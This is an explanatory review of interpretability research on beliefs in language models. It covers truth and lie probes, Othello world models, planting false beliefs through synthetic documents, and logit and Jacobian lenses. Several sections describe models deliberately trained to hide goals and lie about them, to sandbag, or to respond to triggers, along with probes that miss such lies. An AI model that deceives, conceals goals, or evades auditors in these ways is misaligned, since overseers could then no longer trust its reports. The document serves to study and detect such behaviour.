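If a model sincerely holds a false belief, there is no reason to expect its activations to mark the answer as false. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. Refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so its activations must reflect it at some point. Kazei used 784 questions to test whether correctness and refusal could be read from the activations just before the first word of the answer. The baselines were classifiers given only the question and facts about it, such as its subject.

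For Qwen3-1.7B, using activations improved the accuracy of predicting whether an answer would be correct by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. It improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B.

Kazei also checked whether Qwen knew the answers it was refusing to give. Pushing its activations away from refusal made it answer most of these questions, but 77% of the responses were wrong and another 17% were still refusals, so Qwen apparently knew few of the answers. Pushing toward refusal made almost all the wrong answers start with words like "As of", the usual opening of a refusal, but only 30% went on to refuse. Forcing the opening words without pushing the activations had about the same effect. The direction in which the activations were pushed seems to control how the reply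 begins.

In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, activations improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of trivia questions. Most of that advantage remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set and tested it on another. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gained only about 6 points on one of these sets. Kazei suspects the explanation is Llama's training, in which the developers taught it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly. An internal estimate of its own reliability would help a model do this. The published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no such training. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on a comparison of very few models. If it is right, the value of reading activations depends on how a company trained the model, and a result for Llama may not hold for Qwen.

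### One belief behind sixteen responses

Researchers can also try to measure beliefs from behavior alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's responses to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision based on that likelihood.

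Some decisions were the same problem in different words. The model might be asked to say yes if the probability was above one in three, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins two points if the claim is true and loses one if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.4 should say yes in all three cases. The bet is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. At a credence of 0.3 it is worth −0.1, so the answer should be no.

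Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a yes rises with it:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and b must be positive. The researchers estimated a and b for each question, inferred z from some of the responses, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate for wordings and subjects that the researchers had not used to estimate the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

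When the best models were asked directly for a probability, that single answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all their other responses. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

This is good evidence against the worry that models' answers are too unstable to express beliefs, at least for capable models and similar problems. But the models had the relevant facts in front of them and no reason to mislead. The study therefore measured current judgments more than standing beliefs, and its results can't distinguish a belief from a working assumption adopted for one case. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times before stating a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece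 of reasoning came first. That supports attributing some beliefs to a particular conversation, as Chalmers does, though different conversations with the same model still tended to agree.

### When actions don't follow

An agent may also have the right information and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small maze drawn in text. The model had to pick up a key and go through a locked door to reach a goal. Probes estimated from its activations where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. A separate calculation inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The researchers then calculated how much value it gave up on each move:

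belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving up is worth 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, while moving left is worth 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.4, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

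The model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better when it reasoned first. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.268 with reasoning, compared with 0.467 when the model had to move at once. However, the decoded beliefs became vaguer after the reasoning, and the probes became less accurate. In situations absent from their training data, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it.

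The size of the gap is hard to interpret. It is measured on the same moves that the values come from, so values that fit the moves better will tend to produce a smaller gap. The values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before the reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get about 25%. The location may also still have been in the activations after the reasoning, but at tokens other than the three the probes read.

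More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, though three cases can only illustrate the problem. Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that recommended its second-choice move usually made it choose that move, even when it strongly favored another. Adding a direction associated with a move to the activations produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. They warn that other edits might work better. They edited activations connected with choosing a move, not those that represent the model's location, so it remains unclear whether the decoded location guides what the model does.

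### Detecting lies

Lies are the hardest case because the model's answer contradicts its belief, and nobody can label an answer as a lie without knowing what the model believes. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on activations from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cut-off. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

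Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, also doubted that all the models used in such tests were lying. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. They therefore trained 13 models with hidden behaviors and kept only false responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. One model reasoned that a user was a woman and translated the user's sentence into French with feminine forms. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

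Cooney and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. The Apollo probe's median score fell from 0.85 on ordinary models instructed to lie to 0.52 on the specially trained models, where guessing would score 0.5. A new probe, which read the activation where the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models. AUROC does not depend on a single cut-off, so part of the drop came from using cut-offs chosen on ordinary conversations. A second language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies.

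Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with larger probes and about 153,000 training conversations. Most of the falsehoods in these conversations contradicted something in the same conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without first establishing what each model believed. They then tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from the AI Security Institute. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. In one test, two models denied having a particular goal, and only one of them was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although nobody could have told them apart from the text.

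The models' probabilities contained much the same information as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". Suppose "No" has a probability of 10% after a lie and 1% after an honest answer. The model would nearly always reply "Yes", but the probabilities would still separate the two cases. Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the most flexible probe had 0.908. The probe therefore provided more information than the models' replies but typically no more than their probabilities. It did better than the probabilities in some models in another test, where a hint led the model to give an answer it had consistently rejected without the hint. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, both methods were nearly perfect.

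One of the eight models steered business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and behaved normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. That would fit the idea that some beliefs belong to characters, and it would mean that an auditor posing as a free user would find almost nothing.

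But if researchers can explain every missed lie as a sincere statement, no result could count against the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some independent support for such an explanation in the case of a model that hid its mathematical ability. The AUROC was only 0.63 but rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. Even so, Cooney and colleagues are right that the whole field has a circularity problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

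### Asking afterwards

A false answer may also be an accident, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability and so sometimes write a less probable answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. The models could write the false answer even when the true one had a higher probability. In most situations the sampling settings excluded the false answer, but where they allowed it, about one response in five was false.

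A preference for falsehood would be stronger evidence of deception if it depended on what the listener knows. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trading assistant that had used an insider tip. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. These figures are averages across question wordings. In Gemma, the difference was 59 points with positively worded questions but only 8 with negatively worded ones.

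Shkolnikov mainly objects to studies that ask a model what it believed earlier and treat the reply as a record of that belief. The question adds new text, which produces new activations, so the model may form the answer only then. To show this, he told models to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain a secret choice that differed from the others. When he later asked what the choice had been, the answers were spread over the ten options. The answers also changed when he repeated the question, a pattern that another research group had interpreted as a drifting belief. When he instead told the models that their secret choice was number 8, they gave that option a probability of 99.9% and the drift almost disappeared, so they could retain a secret choice once they had one.

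The objection also applies to probes that read activations after a question such as "did you lie?". These probes may detect a judgment that the model makes only when it has to reconsider its answer. A goal trained into the weights existed before the question, but it may not have been active when the model wrote the denial. Activations have an advantage over interviews because researchers can save them before asking anything. In Shkolnikov's game, the saved activations would have been identical in every run, however much the later answers differed.

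## Experiments in which the right belief is known in advance

When a probe reads "true" and the model answers "false", either the probe is wrong or the model is lying. To find out which, researchers would already have to know what the model believes. They can get around this by setting up cases where they know beforehand what the probe should read. Some train a model on a world so small that they can compute its state at every moment. Others train a false claim into a chatbot and then look for it in the activations. In both cases they know what the model ought to represent, which is not quite the same as knowing what it believes.

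### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. The state of the board can therefore be worked out from the list of moves, but only by keeping track of every color change.

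Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it wasn't repeating memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

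The probe with the 1.7% error rate was a small neural network. The same kind of probe misread about 26% of the squares when it used activations from an untrained copy of the model, so the probe alone cannot explain the lower error rate.

Li and colleagues then edited the board encoded in the model's activations. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. To make this change, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the white disc's square as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because the model otherwise partly restored the original board. If the edited board allowed ten moves, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the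 illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Chalmers thinks that edits like these make a stronger case than decoding alone for attributing a propositional attitude to the system.

A probe this flexible might have worked out some of the answer itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt with a linear probe, whose accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% when they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". They could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding one vector per layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to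 0.10. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probes with a baseline that ignores flips and leaves every disc in its original color. The black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy was no evidence that the model tracked the flips. The mine-and-yours probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may have a shortcut, since most of the empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing its representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it apparently uses both the board and the shortcut.

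*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which all learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) extended it to models trained on a mixture of rule variants. Directions found with one variant could edit the boards of another almost as well as that variant's own directions.

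Results from chess are less encouraging. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on lists of chess moves and had them play against opponents designed to trick them into illegal moves. One opponent picked the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply, and it succeeded in at least 97% of games against the models trained on random games. Another picked the move that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If a model chose its moves from the board that the probe decoded, this should have caused many illegal moves. Against a model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, this opponent succeeded in 54% of games, while one that moved at random succeeded in 67%.

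Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their models. Their probes read only the last layer, by which point a model may have finished using the board, so the test is less direct than the Othello edits. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a model uses a board just because a probe can find one.

A chatbot may not keep a complete record of the situation a text describes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts that describe the changing contents of seven boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the final token. The model might work out what is in a box only when a question requires it.

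### Beliefs as probabilities

The moves of an Othello game determine the state of the board, but the text a model reads often leaves several possibilities open, and the model can at best assign them probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used text generated by simple random processes, for which they could calculate an ideal observer's probabilities exactly.

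One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It is always in one of three states: about to write 0 (call this A), about to write 1 (B), or about to write a random digit (R). An observer who knows the pattern but not where the text began gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each digit, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a state = (probability of seeing this digit and ending up in that state) / (total probability of seeing this digit)

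Suppose the first digit is 1. State A cannot have written it. State B always writes 1 and moves to R, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. State R writes 1 half the time and moves to A, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The total probability of a 1 is 1/2, so the process is now in R with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3. If the next digit is 0, the same calculation gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each.

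After "10", then, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "01", but there the observer is certain that the process is in R. The digit after next must be 0 following "01", but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 following "10". A model that represented only its prediction for the next digit would represent the two cases in the same way.

Shai and colleagues used this difference to test a transformer trained on a more complicated process, in which an ideal observer can arrive at 36 distinct sets of probabilities. They fitted a linear map from the model's activations to those probabilities. Distances between the resulting readings matched distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The map worked only when it used all layers together, which makes sense because the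 last layer needs to keep only what matters for the next digit.

For another process, with three hidden states, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal when plotted. The researchers found nearly the same fractal on a plane in the model's residual stream, and the fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which activation. The model had learned only from sequences of tokens, so this is good evidence that predicting text can lead a model to track the hidden states of the process that produces the text. However, a linear map shows only that the information is present. "Belief" also means less here than it does in philosophy, since it refers only to the probabilities an ideal observer would assign.

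Nobody can write down the process that produces ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden process to text that looked natural. Gemma 2 2B wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each step, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of changing to a neighboring one. An ideal observer who knew how the text was generated could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea then trained a small new model on the text alone, using 400,000 of these documents. A linear probe on its activations identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and predicted the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49.

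A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents, so most of this success did not depend on learning the ring. The control could evidently recognize the eight directions from the recent text. The remaining 0.08 plausibly measures what the first model gained by learning how the hidden variable moves. Jerpelea did not test whether the model used any of this to predict text.

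### Readable but not always used

An experiment with flight recommendations did include that test. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined models that choose one of three flights for a user in each of five rounds and learn after each round which flight the user preferred. An ideal assistant would start with a probability for each possible set of preferences about price, departure time, duration and number of stops, and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

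One version of Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. The other learned from the user's true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second did so 69% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately in the first.

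To find out whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 cases in which the ideal assistant strongly favored one preference, such as a liking for low prices. They then replaced each current activation with an equal mixture of itself and that average:

new activation = 0.5 × current activation + 0.5 × average activation

The recommendation should change only where the new belief would change the ideal assistant's recommendation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases that should change and the accuracy on cases that should not, was 0.77 for the imitator and 0.52, close to chance, for the model trained on true choices. Mixing in a random vector of the same length hardly affected the imitator's answers.

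Even in the imitator, the edit worked only in some layers. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but changing it there had no effect on the recommendation. Editing a single token at a single layer also had no effect. The successful edit covered eight layers and more than 30 tokens, so the belief seems to be spread across layers and tokens.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight. With the imitator's beliefs, this gave 86% agreement with the ideal assistant, barely more than the 84% for the imitator's own recommendations. With the other model's beliefs, it gave 78%, compared with 69% for that model's recommendations, so the model had useful information that its recommendations did not fully reflect. Giving this model the imitator's beliefs raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.52 to 0.61, so it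 apparently lacked both good beliefs and a good way of acting on them.

### Who lives where

Decoding a sentence is harder than decoding a user's taste in flights, because a list of the concepts in a sentence doesn't show which ones belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found a way to recover the pairings from a model's activations for texts such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They wrote the facts for these texts themselves, so they knew which pairings the method should recover.

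Their method uses ordinary probes to find the tokens that stand for names, countries, jobs and foods. To match them up, it relies on an earlier finding about how activations combine two kinds of information:

activation = part for the word's meaning + part for what it goes with

Suppose the second part has only two numbers: (1, 0) for Alice, (0.9, 0.1) for Laos, (0, 1) for Bob and (0.1, 0.9) for Peru. The dot product of Laos with Alice is 0.9 and with Bob is 0.1, so the method outputs "Alice lives in Laos". Swapping the second parts for Alice and Bob makes the model treat Alice as the one who lives in Peru.

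To locate the second part in a real model, Feng and colleagues first removed the difference between the pairs, so that the model could only guess which person lived where. They then looked for changes to the activations that restored the correct answers. Because the resulting measure of what goes with what is based on changes that affect the model's answers, it is better evidence than a correlation would be.

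The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, nearly as well as asking the model directly. They were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were when someone had inserted misleading instructions into the prompt, when the model had been trained to answer wrongly in response to a trigger, and when gender stereotypes influenced the answer. In these cases the model seems to have understood the text but answered incorrectly.

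The probes recover what the text asserts. Alice and Bob are invented, so there is no fact about where they live that could make the model right or wrong, and a novel would produce the same kind of reading as a news report. The probes also cover only fixed lists of names, countries, jobs and foods. Chalmers sees the use of structure as progress toward propositional interpretability, but a log of a system's thoughts would also need to include propositions that nobody had anticipated.

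### Training a false belief into a chatbot

A planted belief is closer to the kind of belief people want to know about in chatbots, because it is a claim about the real world that the model may rely on in any conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of planting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B: asserting the claim in a persuasive prompt, directly editing the weights that connect a subject to a fact, and *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which resembles how models first learn facts.

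To plant the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers started with a long description of a world in which this is true. A language model then wrote articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. The researchers trained the target model further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up baking in unrelated conversations. The claims they planted ranged from plausible news about events after the model's original training cutoff to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

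Slocum and colleagues then tested how deep the beliefs went:

- *Generalization.* They asked for things that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness.* They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
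- *Representation.* They checked whether probes read the claim as true.

Editing the weights consistently gave poor results. Claims in a prompt influenced the model's code and estimates, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. It usually kept claims planted with synthetic documents, except for the most absurd ones. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. This looks like the "in-between believing" that Chalmers borrows from Schwitzgebel, or like a belief that is available only in some situations.

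Successfully planting a false belief in a model can help show whether a truth probe tracks the facts or the model's own judgment, which ordinary probe experiments leave open. After a model was trained on synthetic documents supporting a false claim, a truth probe trained on unrelated statements usually classified the planted claim as true and the correct one as false, except in the most absurd cases, so the probe was not simply detecting what is true in the world.

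But the probe usually gave the same reading when the claim was only in the prompt, even though the model abandoned those claims when challenged. So a reading of "true" could come from a stable belief or from a claim the model was going along with for one conversation. Friedman and Duede call the first belief and the second acceptance.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had left alone. They trained a probe on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events, which were the most plausible claims.

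This doesn't mean that the model disbelieved the claims the probe caught. Planting true claims as well showed that the probe wasn't just detecting recent training, but it could have been detecting other traces. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and that the probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seemed. It also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios, which more strongly suggests that the model was only entertaining the claims.

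### One model for any false claim

Planting claims this way requires new training for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained it on synthetic documents, each preceded by a prompt containing the claim that the document supported, and then tested it on claims it had never seen.

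Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Part of that increase comes from the model no longer naming its source. In a smaller test, the original model went along with the claim in 30% of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

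Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into words, to look for signs of disbelief. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on the claim. These words were prominent in the original model and nearly absent in the trained one. As expected, models with a single planted belief showed signs of "false" for other false claims but not for the planted one, so the lens can detect at least some disbelief. The lack of such signs is weaker evidence of belief, because a model might follow a claim without evaluating whether it is true.

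When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the model gave it up more often than models trained on that one claim did. One would expect this if the model sometimes accepted the claim only for the conversation.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose further, but they were now training the model directly on their own measure. They warn that the model may have learned not to mention the prompt without believing the claims any more than before. Similarly, a company that trained a model until an internal detector stopped finding lies could no longer tell whether the model had stopped lying or the detector had stopped working.

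Some hope to use the method to convince a model that nobody is testing it, so that researchers can see how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. In early trials, the marked section did not clearly work better for this than an ordinary prompt. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their model believed statements about its own situation.

### Playing Darwin

Role-play lets researchers compare what a model says in character with what probes read from its activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses ten historical figures and five character types typical of their era. For each character, the researchers wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light waves, and other false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They had models play the characters by prompting them, giving them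 examples in the conversation, or training them on in-character answers. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, also trained models to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview and to describe themselves as that character.

They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The table shows the results for three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

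| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and examples also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's readings. A model trained on in-character answers often withdrew a claim when challenged but kept talking as the character. So in ordinary role-play, something in the activations seems to keep tracking the facts while the character says otherwise. With more intensive training, the character's views start to affect the probe's readings and the model's reasoning.

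The probe readings agreed only loosely with the models' behavior. Models trained on in-character answers defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores. The comparison between rows is also imperfect, because the shift for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, which are very different from claims of outdated science.

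The researchers admit that their probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. This seems to matter here, because outdated theories are plausible falsehoods. After training on in-character answers, statements that the characters believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 before training, well above ordinary falsehoods.

The +0.124 figure for Open Character Training also appears in the paper as a result for layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text, so results from that layer are doubtful. The finding doesn't depend on layer 30, because the comparable shift was larger (+0.201) at layer 56, where the probe passed this check.

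Prompts changed the truth readings in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues but had little effect here, probably in large part because the prompts were different. A persuasive prompt presents the cake temperature as a fact, whereas an instruction to be Darwin doesn't imply that the ether exists. The two studies also scored the probes differently.

### Beliefs that nobody planted

Researchers plant beliefs mainly to test whether their methods would also work on the beliefs a chatbot acquired in its original training. A method that can't find a claim the model learned from 40,000 documents is unlikely to find subtler ones. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted claim is recent, isolated and unusually heavily documented, and a probe might depend on those properties. Sutradhar and Roger also report that planting a single claim made models worse at telling real people, places and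 things from invented ones, so truth readings from these models may not be typical of a normal model.

In most of these experiments, the researchers also knew what to look for. They labeled the squares of the board, listed the possible countries or wrote the false claim themselves. To find a belief that nobody planted, someone first has to think of the right question. Anthropic made the search more realistic by training a model to hide an objective and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it was.

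Planting a belief also leaves some doubt about what the model believes. Researchers know which claim they trained into the model, but they rely on its behavior and on probes to judge whether it came to believe the claim. If these conflict, as they did for prompted claims, the researchers have to decide which to trust. Small worlds avoid part of this problem, because the rules of Othello determine what the board should be. But the rules don't show whether Othello-GPT believes anything about the board, or whether a chatbot stores its view of a disputed question in a similarly tidy form.

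## Reading unspoken words and early conclusions

Unlike a probe, which can only find a belief that someone has thought to label, a lens needs no labels. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, including some that may appear in neither the model's input nor its answer. A lens can therefore reveal things nobody suspected, though a list of words does not by itself show what the model believes. Researchers have also trained probes to predict a model's final answer while the model is still writing out its reasoning. They hope to use both methods to read what a model has computed but not yet written.

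### Borrowing the model's last step

The simplest lens is the *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. A model's last step uses a dot product to give every token a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This can work because much of what the middle layers add to the residual stream is still there at the end.

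*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 of the gibberish that the logit lens produces in early layers. To name the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model has to identify the planet as Mars and then its color as red. The logit lens lists both "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in earlier layers it lists fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

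A *tuned lens* learns a separate correction for each layer and is trained to match the model's eventual output, so it predicts that output well but is bad at showing the intermediate steps. In the Mars example, its top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward.

### What the model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed the *Jacobian lens*, which relies on measuring how a small change in an activation affects later layers. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the final layer's vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "carpet". If a middle layer's activation is (0, 2), the logit lens gives "carpet" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. But suppose raising the second number in the middle layer by 0.01 raises the first number in the final layer by 0.01, and raising the first number in the middle layer raises the second in the final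 layer by the same amount. The later layers then swap the two numbers, so the Jacobian lens converts (0, 2) to (2, 0), which gives "spider" the higher score.

A table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later number, is called a Jacobian matrix. In a real model the effects depend on the text, so the researchers average them:

J = average of (change in the final vector at this token or a later one) / (small change in the activation at this token)

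The average covers all the tokens in 1,000 prompts, and each layer has its own J. The lens then applies the model's last step to the corrected activation:

word probabilities = softmax(U × norm(J × activation))

Here U is the table of token vectors, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the final vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J leaves the vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

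The averaging is what separates the words a model is disposed to say from the ones it is about to say in one particular text. Imagine strengthening an activation for "spider" in three texts and measuring how much more likely the model becomes to use each of four words. The numbers here are invented:

| Text | spider | eight | web | venom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About legs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| About building | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
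| About bites | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In every single text, some other word gains more than "spider". Only "spider" gains in all of them, so it has the highest average.

Most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later words, according to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation. The review uses the sentence about Michael Jordan to explain why this helps. At the token "Jordan", the model has already retrieved "basketball", but that is unlikely to be the next word, so a lens that considers only the next word can easily miss it.

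The review also suggests why a trained correction does worse. Training picks up whatever tends to accompany an activation by the final layer, including what later layers have yet to compute. A tiny change to the activation is too small to set off much of that computation. The contrast may not be absolute, since *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged matrix to the best possible linear readout and traces the differences to nonlinear effects and to activations that don't follow a bell curve.

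### Swapping a spider for an ant

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8", but the Jacobian lens listed it in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" lens directions in the activation and left everything else the same. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would now have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed to "6".

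They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, picking the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

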